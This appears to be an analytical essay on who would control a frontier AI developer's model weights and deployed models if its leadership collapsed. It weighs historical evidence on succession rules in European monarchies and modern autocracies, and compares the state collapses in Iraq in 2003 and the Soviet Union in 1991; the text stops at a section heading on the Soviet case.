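# Succession planning for frontier AI developers: who controls the models if the leadership collapses

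## What a frontier AI developer controls and how its leadership can fail

Succession planning for a frontier AI developer means deciding in advance who will control the company's models if it suddenly loses its leaders. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known examples. Ordinary companies also plan for the loss of a chief executive, mostly to reassure investors and keep the business running. An AI developer has two further problems. Its most valuable asset is a computer file, which someone with the right access could copy in an afternoon, and its leaders decide which models are safe enough to release and when to withdraw them.

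A leadership collapse is the sudden loss of the people or bodies whose orders a developer's staff normally follow. By late 2026, such a collapse would affect many people outside the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 2026) reported that the company had released its newest general-use model, Claude Fable 5, to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic released a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, only to selected partners. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts.

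The developers' safety rules also depend on somebody being in charge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared twelve companies' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine set conditions for halting the deployment of a model. Such a condition works only if an officer decides it has been met and orders the halt, and the staff obey.

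### Weights and deployed models

Today's AI models consist mostly of numbers. Training starts with nearly random numbers, runs the model on enormous amounts of data, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to reduce the model's errors. The final numbers are the model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, describes them as the parameters that encode an AI's core intelligence. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model, even without the permission of the company that trained it.

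Anthropic and OpenAI keep the sizes of their leading models secret, so the example here is an open model, Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on July 27, 2026. The weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers in 1.56 terabytes of files, according to Hyperstack, a cloud company that has run the model. They would fit on one portable drive, and a ten-gigabit-per-second network link at full speed would transfer them in about 21 minutes.

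Running the model takes more equipment, because the fast memory of specialised chips (GPUs) must hold all the weights as well as the text being processed. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a program for serving models, lists eight B300 chips as the easiest setup on Nvidia hardware. Hyperstack used 32 older H100 chips for $64 an hour. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026).

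These figures are all for a single installation, which would cost about $46,000 a month at Hyperstack's price. A small company or a criminal group could afford that. Serving hundreds of millions of people requires many such installations, in data centres that few firms own. In a struggle over a developer, a breakaway group with a copy of the weights could therefore use the model for its own ends fairly cheaply, but it could not easily take over the developer's customers.

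The copied weights would still be worth a great deal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that training a frontier model requires hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, and that the weights are the end product. It also warns that an adversary with the weights could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That record is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from companies with stable management, whose security teams knew whom they worked for.

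A developer also owns the techniques and design know-how behind its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the weights, which a company can gather on secured servers, with this know-how, which is scattered through code, documents, conversations and the memories of staff. A company could therefore keep every copy of its weights and still lose much of its ability to improve the model.

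A deployed model is one that customers or staff are using. Customers never receive the weights. Their requests go to a data centre, where a machine with the weights in memory computes the answer and sends it back. Separate software checks the requests and answers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share the same underlying model, and much of the difference between them is in their safeguards. With Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check for dangerous requests about hacking and redirect them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who took the weights without the classifiers would have a less restrained system than the one the public uses.

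The data centre often belongs to another company. In October 2023 OpenAI said it shared its unreleased and proprietary weights with no one except Microsoft, its technology partner, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, now also sells access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, along with models from Anthropic and xAI, through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS runs each developer's models in special accounts inside its own cloud, and that the developers cannot access those accounts.

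### Formal authority, custody and operational control

"Control" of a model can therefore mean several things, and a succession plan has to keep them apart.

- Formal authority is the legal right to decide, under a charter, contract, statute or court order.
- Custody is the practical ability to copy, move, run or delete the weights.
- Operational control is the practical ability to start, change or stop a deployed model.

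The difference between legal authority over a model and technical access to it hardly matters while the leadership is functioning, because engineers carry out the chief executive's decisions and the cloud partner does what the customer asks. If the leadership collapses, however, a director may have full legal authority to stop a model but lack the password, which may be held by an engineer who has no right to use it.

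Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 involved all three. Anthropic released both models on June 9. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, it received a US government export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from accessing the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the directive the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model.

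The government and Anthropic both exercised formal authority that evening. The government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners only. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it decided to cut off everyone. The government could forbid access, but Anthropic decided how to withdraw it, and somebody at the company had to make that decision within hours.

Operational control was split among more parties. Anthropic could switch the models off on its own website and API, but it had to ask Amazon to revoke access on Bedrock. In a notice posted at 01:26 UTC, about four hours after the directive arrived, Amazon wrote that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions (reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia*, 2026). Amazon complied, as one would expect when a known customer makes a request backed by a government order.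 If two rival groups of Anthropic executives had sent opposite requests, Amazon's staff would have had to choose between them.

Withdrawing a model from customers leaves its weights in the developer's custody, so Anthropic could bring both models back without rebuilding anything. It restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on June 26. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1 and to those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft somewhat later.

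This withdrawal happened under a leadership that everyone recognised, but even then it can be hard for outsiders to tell who would make such a decision. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that at OpenAI the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and a safety committee of the nonprofit parent can halt the release. He could not find an equally clear answer in the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions.

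### Six ways leadership fails

A developer can lose its leadership in at least six ways, and the kind of control disrupted first varies among them. The sequences below are typical, but individual cases may differ.

- Incapacity or death: formal authority goes first, because nobody can use the chief executive's powers until a deputy or the board steps in. The models keep running and the engineers keep their access, unless the leader personally held a key that nobody else has.
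- Resignation: formal authority again, though usually with some notice, so that the board can name a replacement before the leader's last day. A leader who has resigned can also still answer the telephone, which makes the handover of passwords and unwritten arrangements much easier than after a death.
- Ouster: formal authority comes into dispute, as at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors. Custody is at risk soon afterwards, since each side has a reason to lock the other out.
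- Mass departure of staff: operational control suffers first, because the people who know how to run, repair and stop the models have left. The board's legal powers remain intact, with fewer people to carry out its orders.
- Insolvency or acquisition: formal authority moves first, to a buyer or in part to a court and the creditors. Custody tends to follow, because the weights are among the most valuable things the company has to sell.
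- State compulsion: an order such as the one of June 2026 overrides the company's formal authority and reaches operational control within hours. If officials seize the servers instead, custody goes first.

Losing a few staff at a time is the most common of these failures. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines within a year, and that Google had lost two prominent researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic in a single month. It also noted that frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the employees who stay. None of these companies collapsed. When people leave gradually, managers have time to replace them and pass on what they know, but they would not have that time if several hundred people left in one week.

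One failure can also set off another. An ouster may lead to a mass resignation, which may frighten lenders or invite a takeover. If a company has planned for each event separately, the deputy it named for one may have just left because of another.

### Power vacuums and succession rules

A power vacuum is a period in which nobody's claim to give orders is generally accepted. A leadership collapse need not produce one. If the chief executive dies in the morning and everyone takes instructions from the deputy by the afternoon, there is no vacuum. A vacuum can also exist when a company has a lawful new chief executive, if the engineers and cloud partners ignore that person.

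The usual remedy is a succession rule, which determines in advance who takes over when a leader goes. Anthropic has an elaborate one for its board, described in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report of October 2026. The company's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, while an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the directors. Once most of the founders have left and their special shares have lapsed, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. Even if the trust lost its own shares to someone with no commitment to the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

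These provisions cover a slow handover from one generation to the next, and they distribute formal authority in the form of votes and board seats. They would be of little help to an engineer who receives two contradictory orders in one evening.

The general argument for succession rules is that agreeing on one beforehand prevents a fight. Managers, engineers and cloud partners each want to obey whoever everyone else will obey, because backing the loser would hurt them. If they all know the rule, they can predict what the others will do, and a challenger gets no followers. On this view, the content of the rule matters less than whether everyone knows it and expects it to hold.

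The argument depends on two conditions that a developer cannot take for granted. First, people have to agree on who the successor is under the rule, which is easy after a death and much harder after a disputed dismissal. Second, the people with custody and operational control have to follow the successor, although the rule gives them no new reason to do so except their guess about what everyone else will do. Frontier developers are too few and too young to show how often these conditions hold. States have replaced their rulers under rules of every kind for centuries, and their record is the best available test of the claim.

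## Do agreed succession rules prevent conflict? The evidence from monarchies and dictatorships

Between 1000 and 1800, most Europeans lived under a monarch. Each monarch's death brought a period of insecurity that lasted until a successor was firmly on the throne, the political scientist Jørgen Møller writes in *The perennial problem of succession* (OUPblog, 2022). Civil wars and foreign invasions often broke out during these periods. Succession rules differed between kingdoms, and some kingdoms changed theirs, so researchers can check which rules went with peaceful handovers. They have since made similar comparisons among modern dictatorships.

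### How a named heir can prevent a fight

Suppose that a ruler has died and a general must decide whether to declare for one of two claimants. Backing the winner pays 1, in offices and favours. Backing the loser costs 2, because the winner will punish him. Waiting pays 0. If the general thinks a claimant will win with probability p, backing that claimant is worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2.

This is above zero only if p is greater than two thirds.

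With no agreed rule and two evenly matched claimants, p is one half for each. Backing either is worth −0.5, so the general waits. The other generals reason the same way, so neither claimant gains a following and the power vacuum lasts until something changes the odds. One claimant may change them by seizing the palace, since after a successful coup everyone knows whom to follow.

Now suppose the law names one of the two as heir, and everyone knows it. If the general puts the heir's chance of winning at 80%, backing the heir is worth 0.4 and backing the rival is worth −1.4. The heir's real chance depends mostly on how many people declare for him, so each declaration raises it further. The rule works because it raises everyone's estimate together. A private letter from the old ruler to the general would do much less, because the general would still have to guess what the others believed.

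By the same arithmetic, this can go wrong in two ways. First, if the law is ambiguous, each camp may read it in favour of its own claimant and put his chance of winning at 80%. Both camps then commit themselves, although one of them must be wrong, and they fight a war that undecided generals would have put off. Second, if the winner is likely to kill his rivals, a claimant loses 2 by waiting, the same as if he fought and lost, so he does better to fight however poor his chances are.

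### European monarchs, 1000 to 1800

In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) tested the idea on 961 monarchs of 42 European states. They compared three succession rules. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherits. Under agnatic seniority, common in early Slavic states such as Poland and Kiev, the throne passes to the ruler's brothers, from eldest to youngest, before it reaches the next generation. Under elective monarchy, the nobles choose the king, usually from within the royal family. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

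| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Rulers were deposed roughly once every 135 years of rule under primogeniture, once every 25 years under election and once every 16 years under seniority (the average reign divided by the share of rulers deposed).

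Part of this gap could come from other differences between the states, or from a general calming of European politics. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore used survival analysis, which estimates the risk of deposition at each point in a reign. After adjusting for trends over time, they estimated that the risk was 75% lower under primogeniture than under election. When they also adjusted for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, it was 63% lower. Twelve of the states changed their succession rule during the period, and comparing each of these states before and after the change gave a reduction of about 66%.

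Kokkonen and Sundell counted a succession law only if at least one succession had followed it and the new monarch had then lasted a year. They wanted to exclude laws that existed only on paper, but the test also excludes laws that failed the first time anyone needed them. The results therefore describe only rules that had already worked once, which limits what a planner can take from them. Poland adopted primogeniture in 1791, but its neighbours conquered it before anyone could inherit under the new law, so that law is not in the data.

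Overthrowing a living king also differs from fighting over the succession after he dies. In a 2020 paper, Kokkonen and Sundell studied civil wars after monarchs died of natural causes, using data from 28 states over 800 years. Rebels tend to strike when a country is already in turmoil, so a war that follows a coup may have causes older than the coup. A fatal illness can come at any time, so if civil wars cluster after natural deaths, the succession itself is probably the cause.

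Opalo's blog post *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* quotes a paper's abstract, which reports that successions "substantially increased the risk of civil war" and that primogeniture could reduce it. Succession wars declined drastically when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones. The evidence that successions are dangerous is stronger than the evidence that primogeniture helps, because chance determines when a king dies but not which succession rule his kingdom follows.

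Kokkonen and Sundell reached similar results in *The Politics of Succession*, a 2022 book written with Møller. In *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, Kokkonen and Sundell report that primogeniture was associated with fewer civil wars at successions, fewer coups and longer-lived dynasties in 27 monarchies. The medieval historian Jonathan Lyon objected in his 2023 review, *Kokkonen et al., The Politics of Succession*, that the book favours states that looked modern by 1800 and neglects other kinds, such as the Holy Roman Empire, which drops out of the data after 1356. He also pointed to imperial China, one of the most stable states in history, which did not practise primogeniture.

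In a larger study, *Storm from the Steppes*, Smith (2025) assembled more than 300 dynasties from across Europe and Asia and grouped together those in which one son inherited the whole realm, whether custom or the ruler had picked him. This group includes the ethnic Han dynasties of China, whose emperors could choose any of their sons. Rulers in the group reigned for just over 15 years on average, compared with about six for all others. Some of that difference arises simply because sons come to the throne younger than brothers do and have longer to live. Still, it seems that a realm could do without a strict order of birth as long as people knew which son would inherit.

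### The danger from the heir

Agnatic seniority ought to have worked well, if a known heir were all that mattered. Everyone could see which brother came next. Yet these monarchs fared worst of all, and in the states that changed their rules the risk of deposition was about 2.6 times as high under seniority as under election. (In the comparison across all states, the difference was too uncertain to count once Kokkonen and Sundell had allowed for religion and other factors.)

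The political scientist John Herz described the likely reason in 1952 and called it the crown-prince problem. An heir gains the throne as soon as the ruler is gone, and his position brings him allies and money that he can use to remove the ruler early. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that primogeniture reduces this danger because a son is usually much younger than his father. The son can wait 20 years and still expect a long reign, while a brother nine years younger than the king may die before him.

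The European figures fit Tullock's argument. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by sons. That number probably exaggerates the effect, because rebels who overthrow a king have good reason to keep his son off the throne, so in some cases the deposition may be why a son did not succeed. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge this problem and do not treat the result as final.

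Succession by seniority shows that the content of a rule matters even when everybody knows the rule. A clear rule can settle whom people should obey after the ruler's death but also make an early death more likely. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a named deputy with a strong reason to want the chief executive gone soon.

Naming an heir can also provoke the people who were passed over. Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, gives the example of Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe. Once Mugabe had firmly established his wife as his successor, the rival candidate could take power only through a coup, and Mugabe fell. Mexico's ruling party avoided this for decades. Under a custom called the *dedazo*, each president chose his successor from the cabinet, but he pretended that three or four ministers were in the running and announced his choice as late as possible.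 The party then united behind the winner before the losers could act. Power changed hands peacefully 11 times between 1934 and 2000.

In Mexico, everybody knew the procedure and the date, but not who the successor would be. This arrangement suits a leader who leaves on a fixed schedule. It would have been much less useful if a president had died suddenly in his second year, before choosing a successor.

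### Wars over the rule, and contests without one

Several of Europe's worst wars began as disagreements about what the succession rule was. In 1066 both William of Normandy and Harold Godwinson claimed to be the true heir to England. Kings at the time could appoint their successors but often changed their minds, so it was hard to tell which promise counted. The Hundred Years' War began in 1337 with a dispute over whether a claim to the French throne could pass through a woman. Wars over the Spanish, Polish and Austrian successions followed in the eighteenth century.

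In these wars, each side could claim to be defending the rightful heir. A rule that covers the ordinary case, such as a king with a healthy adult son, may not clearly settle who inherits when the king has only a daughter or a distant cousin. Ambitious people also have the most to gain from stretching the law in these unusual cases. Primogeniture made such cases rarer but did not eliminate them. Once lawyers had fully worked out the principle, they could identify an heir from almost any family tree, though Kokkonen and Sundell note that this was much harder in the Middle Ages.

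The Ottoman Empire, at the opposite extreme, had no formal succession rule for two centuries, as Sharman describes. The sultan sent his sons to govern different provinces, and when he died they raced to the capital. The one who won over the court and the army became sultan, and the others were murdered. A prince who stayed at home would have died anyway, so fighting was better than waiting, whatever his odds.

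This was a cruel way to choose a ruler, but the empire outlived many such contests, and each winner had shown that he could defeat his rivals, which birth alone does not show. Smith explains why that could matter more than stability. Across much of Asia, warfare depended on fast-moving cavalry whose commanders could easily desert an unsuccessful leader. A realm could grow or collapse after a few battles, so it needed an able adult in charge, and a child king was a serious risk. Smith scored each dynasty by whether it relied on such cavalry wholly, partly or not at all. Each step towards full reliance lowered the probability of father-to-son succession by roughly 30 percentage points. The early Ottomans' military elite was not purely nomadic, but they still faced many of the same pressures.

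Incompetent heirs also harmed Europe's monarchies. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2020) found a strong link between the intellectual ability of European rulers and the performance of their states from the tenth to the eighteenth century. To check that able rulers caused the success, they used royal inbreeding, which had made some heirs less able more or less at random. Kokkonen and Sundell found that foreign enemies were at first more likely to depose monarchs in states with primogeniture, and that the rule took 200 to 300 years to become an advantage against outsiders. An AI company can fall behind its competitors in a few months, so it would struggle to tolerate a bad leader for benefits that arrive so late.

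### Modern dictatorships

Few modern dictators leave power to their children. In *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, Brownlee (2007) studied 258 non-monarchical rulers since the Second World War. He found that powerful insiders accepted the ruler's son mainly where they had never chosen a leader through a party. Where the ruler had himself risen through a party, his successor usually came from it too. In both cases, insiders seem to have avoided an open struggle by choosing a method they expected to work.

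Many constitutions name an official, often the vice president, to take over when the leader dies or leaves. In *Countering Coups* (2017), Frantz and Stein found fewer coup attempts in dictatorships that had institutionalised succession rules. They argued that such rules make ambitious insiders more patient, because some of them have more to gain from waiting their turn than from plotting. Since coups might themselves influence which countries adopt rules, they also used instrumental variables, a technique that relies on an outside factor that affects whether a country has a rule but has no other connection with coups. The result held, but such a factor is hard to find, and nobody can fully prove that it has no other connection.

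In *Winning the Game of Thrones*, Meng (2021) studied constitutional rules in African autocracies and found that peaceful transitions were more likely where the vice president was the formal successor. A vice president has access to money and other resources, which discourages rival factions from challenging the procedure. Naming a successor who lacks a power base is ineffective. An earlier version of the paper covered 47 African countries from 1960 to 2005. It found that regimes with a written rule and a clearly designated successor were more likely to go through several successions, whether or not they had a long-standing ruling party, according to a New Economic School seminar notice, *Anne Meng presented her paper* (2017).

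Meng's finding is in tension with Herz's, because the resources a successor needs to take office safely would also help him stage a coup. Some researchers, including Meng, respond that a strong deputy protects the leader. They argue that a deputy who will inherit if he waits has an interest in the existing order, so plotters must defeat two people instead of one. Whether this protection outweighs the risk of a coup by the deputy probably depends on how long he expects to wait and how sure he is of keeping his place. Leaders who often replace their deputies to keep them weak reduce that risk, but they also give each deputy a reason to act before he is replaced.

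Assassinations offer a further test, since whether an attempt succeeds is partly luck. Jones and Olken (2009) studied how leaders' deaths affect institutions and war by comparing attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. Sharman cites a 2008 study by Iqbal and Zorn, who found less political instability after an assassination in countries that had succession rules. An assassination is closer to an AI developer's situation than a coup is, because the leader disappears without warning.

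Even without good succession rules, a regime usually survives its ruler's death. In another paper, Sharman cites an estimate that an autocracy has a 25% chance of collapsing after its leader dies. So one peaceful transition after a death in a country with a succession rule is weak evidence that the rule works.

Rules do less to restrain people who want to replace the whole system. The Loop's *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won't prevent your overthrow* reports that parties and legislatures make coups less likely when the plotters want only to change the leader, but have almost no effect on coups against the regime. The protection therefore applied to less than 38% of coup attempts. Succession rules probably have the same limit, because someone who intends to abolish a monarchy has no reason to care who is next in line.

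### Do rules create stability, or do stable rulers adopt rules?

All these comparisons share a weakness, because rulers choose their succession rules and those who already feel safe may be more willing to name an heir. Suppose rivals will depose 10% of 100 secure rulers and 50% of 100 insecure ones, whether or not they have a succession rule. If 80 of the secure rulers and 20 of the insecure ones adopt a rule, 18 of the 100 rulers with a rule will fall, compared with 42 of the 100 without one. A researcher who saw only those totals might conclude that the rule had more than halved the risk of being deposed.

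Sharman found evidence that modern autocrats do behave like this. He used machine learning to estimate the risk of a coup for about 2,400 country-years in 103 countries, and found that autocracies were less likely to have a vice president when the risk was high. He concludes that the protection successors appear to provide is "potentially spurious" and that researchers need to test it again, though he leaves open that some of the effect may be real.

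Meng had argued the reverse, that leaders who expect trouble are the ones who write succession rules, because secure leaders can manage without them. The disagreement affects how to read every figure above, since simple comparisons understate the effect of rules if threatened leaders adopt them and overstate it if secure leaders do. Sharman's account seems somewhat better supported for modern regimes, because he measures coup risk more directly and uses a worldwide sample. Meng's evidence on this point came only from sub-Saharan Africa and varied with how she measured a leader's strength.

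For the European monarchies, the best answer to this objection is to compare each state with itself over time, which removes the influence of factors that stay the same, such as geography. Across all states, monarchs with a parliament ran about half the risk of deposition of those without one, but this difference vanished within individual states. The effect of primogeniture, however, was nearly unchanged. The comparison still cannot rule out that kings adopted primogeniture just when they had become strong enough to impose it on their nobles.

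The evidence that primogeniture helped whole states survive is weaker. Kokkonen and Sundell point out that of the 19 states that kept primogeniture throughout the period, 10 survived to the end of it and eight merged peacefully into larger states through royal marriages and unions. None of the 11 states that never adopted it survived. But eight of those 11, among them Kiev, Serbia and the Byzantine Empire, lay in eastern or south-eastern Europe, nearer to the cavalry armies that Smith describes, and might have fallen under any succession rule.

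Agreed succession rules seem more likely to reduce conflict moderately than to have no effect. Researchers have found an effect in medieval kingdoms and in modern African states, using different methods and studying different outcomes, and selection would have to explain all of these results. The size of the effect is much less certain. The two-thirds reduction among European monarchs is the most careful estimate, but it is too high if kings adopted the rule when they were already strong.

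### How much of the claim holds

Backing the wrong claimant is less dangerous in a company than at a royal court. A general might have been executed for it, but an AI engineer can probably find another job within weeks. If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth −0.25, supporting a claimant with an even chance is worth 0.375, so there is no reason to wait. A dispute between two evenly matched executives could therefore split a company within hours, whereas courtiers might have hesitated to choose between two princes. The dispute would be less violent, but a clear succession rule would have to be in place before it began.

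More frequent handovers also mean more chances of a fight. *The Changing of the Guard*, by Cornell, Knutsen and colleagues, compares a thousand years of European successions with two centuries of worldwide ones. It found succession-related civil war more likely in some fairly democratic systems than in some autocratic ones, mainly because democracies change leaders more often. Over the last 200 years, the number of successions rose dramatically while the total violence rose only slightly, so the average handover must have become less violent. A company that replaces its leaders every few years needs a rule that works every time, though regular use gives people reason to trust it.

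Agreed succession rules do not always prevent conflict, since kings with well-known heirs still fell to their own brothers. But a rule does make a struggle for power less likely if it picks out one person in every case that may arise, if the people whose obedience counts all know it, and if the successor has enough resources to take over but more to gain from waiting than from moving early. Even then, it constrains only people who want the institution to continue. It could have done little for Iraq in 2003 or the Soviet Union in 1991, because the state that was supposed to enforce the rules disappeared.

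## Iraq in 2003 and the Soviet arsenal in 1991: two collapses compared

American troops took Baghdad on April 9, 2003, three weeks after they invaded Iraq, ending Saddam Hussein's government. The Soviet Union ended more quietly in December 1991, when its president, Mikhail Gorbachev, resigned on television. Each state left behind huge stocks of weapons and many armed men who had taken orders from leaders who were now gone. In Iraq, looters emptied the arms depots and an insurgency began within weeks. In the former Soviet Union, there is no confirmed case of a missing nuclear warhead, although thousands of warheads were left in newly independent countries.

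### Baghdad without a government

The American plan depended on Iraq's institutions surviving the loss of their leaders. Ministries were supposed to carry on under new heads, and regular army units would "capitulate and provide internal security", according to the war plan quoted in GAO's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2007), a report by the US Congress's auditors. Instead, soldiers and policemen went home, officials abandoned their offices, and looters stripped most public buildings bare.

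The occupying troops mostly watched the looting. *An Autopsy of the Iraq Debacle* (Byman, 2008) describes an American officer who later recalled smoking a cigar on a Baghdad street corner while men carried off a sofa. It had not occurred to him that stopping them was his job. L. Paul Bremer, the former diplomat who soon took charge of the occupation, has said that the troops had no orders to stop the looting (Middle East Forum, *Ambassador L. Paul Bremer III on Iraq*).

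It was also unclear who would govern. On April 28 a retired American general, Jay Garner, brought more than 200 Iraqi leaders together in Baghdad, and they resolved to form an interim government at their next meeting in four weeks. On May 6 President Bush appointed Bremer to run the country through a new body, the Coalition Provisional Authority, and the early handover was dropped. Bremer landed on May 12. *Occupying Iraq* (Dobbins, Jones and colleagues, 2009), a RAND history of the Authority, reports that he had full executive, legislative and judicial powers but no direct authority over 98% of the official American personnel in Iraq, because they answered to the military.

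### The two orders of May 2003

Bremer issued Coalition Provisional Authority Order 1 on May 16. It barred members of the top four ranks of Saddam's Baath Party from public employment. It also removed full party members of any rank from the top three levels of management in government institutions, as the Middle East Institute explains. The order covered hospitals, universities and state-owned companies. The International Center for Transitional Justice (2013) criticised the policy for dismissing people based on their rank rather than their conduct.

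Bremer expected the order to affect about 20,000 people. RAND and the Council on Foreign Relations put the number at about 30,000. *US Blunders in Iraq* (Pfiffner, 2010) puts it at 85,000 to 100,000, including 40,000 schoolteachers who had joined the party only to keep their jobs. In the health ministry, Pfiffner writes, a third of the staff had to leave, including eight of the 12 most senior officers. Bremer had intended to let people with clean records return, but he handed the reviews to Iraqi politicians who had little interest in reinstating their old enemies. He has since called that a mistake, and he eventually forced the rehiring of several thousand teachers.

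Order 2, dated May 23, dissolved the army, the defence ministry and the intelligence services. The Coalition Provisional Authority (2003) justified this in the preamble by citing the old regime's use of such bodies for torture and repression. Pfiffner counts 385,000 people in the armed forces and 50,000 in presidential security units. He also counts 285,000 from the interior ministry, mainly police, but RAND's history shows that Bremer kept the police.

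The order did not arrange to pay the soldiers or find them other work. The Authority promised stipends to career personnel a month later and took another month to begin paying them. By then it had dismissed several hundred thousand men who had military training, knew where the weapons were, and in many cases supported large families. They also had a grievance, because American aircraft had dropped leaflets before the war promising that soldiers who refused to fight would have a place in the new army.

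According to a reconstruction excerpted on the history website Bunk, relatively unknown mid-level Pentagon officials drafted both orders, and those who introduced them did not consider either especially important. Bremer told the president and the National Security Council about Order 2 the day before he issued it. Nobody objected, and he took that as approval. Colin Powell, the secretary of state and a former general, was out of town and learned of the decision afterwards.

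### The unguarded depots

Iraq had stored hundreds of thousands of tons of conventional munitions around the country. American commanders had to choose between guarding these sites and racing to Baghdad, and the war plan put Baghdad first. The plan's other priority was finding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which turned out not to exist. When soldiers searched a depot and found none, Army guidance did not require them to guard the conventional munitions there.

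GAO found that the planners had made no backup plan in case the Iraqi army failed to provide security. Investigators who surveyed former Republican Guard bases between April and June 2003 concluded that organised groups had done much of the looting, probably with help from Iraqi military personnel. Early in 2004, the coalition reviewed 401 sites and rated most of them low risk because their owners had abandoned them or looters had taken everything.

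The Pentagon did not start a central programme to destroy the munitions until August 2003. By late 2006 it had spent more than a billion dollars, and the programme and military units together had accounted for over 417,000 tons. Posting a few thousand guards in April 2003 would have cost far less. Nobody knew how much was left, and GAO put the missing material at anywhere from thousands to millions of tons. Insurgents used looted explosives in roadside bombs, and such bombs caused about half of all American combat casualties in Iraq, according to a 2005 congressional study that GAO cites.

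### The insurgency and its causes

At first the violence was scattered, with little central direction. Former officers, intelligence officials, tribal chiefs and criminals formed small groups, often through ties from Saddam's security services. Byman reports several hundred attacks on coalition forces in June 2003 and about 1,000 in November. American deaths from hostile action rose from 15 to 58 over the same months. *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War* (Rayburn, Sobchak and colleagues), the Army's own history, lists those who moved into the power vacuum that summer: Sunni resistance groups, Islamic terrorists, Shia militants, Kurdish factions and the Iranian government. It concludes that Orders 1 and 2 made the situation "far worse".

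Bremer has always rejected the charge that he disbanded an army. He told Lopez, who interviewed him for *National Review*, that no Iraqi unit was intact when Baghdad fell, and that Shia conscripts who had gone home would never return to an army they hated. RAND's historians agree that the army had already dissolved, and note that Iraq's descent into chaos began before the Authority existed, so neither order can have been its immediate cause. American soldiers killed 15 Iraqis in Fallujah on April 28, before either order was issued, and unrest was regular in the city from then on.

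Pfiffner replies that the soldiers had gone home because the Americans asked them to. By mid-May an American colonel, Paul Hughes, had registered 137,000 who wanted their jobs back, and most of the army could return within two weeks, according to intelligence estimates. Powell similarly said that the troops might have left but the unit structure was still there.

Both accounts can be true. The army had stopped functioning in April, but its officers still knew their men and many wanted to come back, so for a few weeks the Americans could probably have reassembled part of it. Order 2 ended that possibility. RAND's historians themselves think it would have been better to put everyone on inactive status, keep paying them and recall people selectively. They think failing to bring back more soldiers quickly did more harm than formally dissolving the army.

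The shortage of troops is a better explanation for the looting. The invasion force in Iraq numbered fewer than 185,000 in May and fell by roughly 30,000 in the following months, while the usual estimates for an occupation of that size were about 500,000. Byman doubts that more troops alone would have stopped the insurgency, because American soldiers had little training in counterinsurgency and a bigger force would have looked even more like a permanent occupation. But guarding a depot or a ministry doesn't require counterinsurgency training, so more soldiers with orders to protect buildings could have prevented much of the damage done in April.

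The hardest factor to weigh is sectarian politics. Sunni Arabs had dominated the state under Saddam, but Shia Arabs made up more than 60% of the population. The Sunnis would have lost their position under any government that represented the majority, whatever Bremer did about the army. Many Shia and Kurds wanted a harsher purge than the one he ordered. The Governing Council he set up in July also shared out posts by sect and ethnicity, a practice known as *muhassasa*, which *Iraq's Mafia State* (2023) blames for much of the later corruption.

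Some violence was therefore likely under any policy. Byman thinks that better decisions would have reduced the violence and the chance of a full insurgency, but that no single change would have transformed the outcome. This seems about right. The lack of troops let the disorder start, and the unguarded depots supplied weapons. The orders then gave the insurgency experienced leaders, and the struggle between communities kept the violence going long after the Americans had changed their minds about the rest.

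### The Soviet briefcases during the August coup

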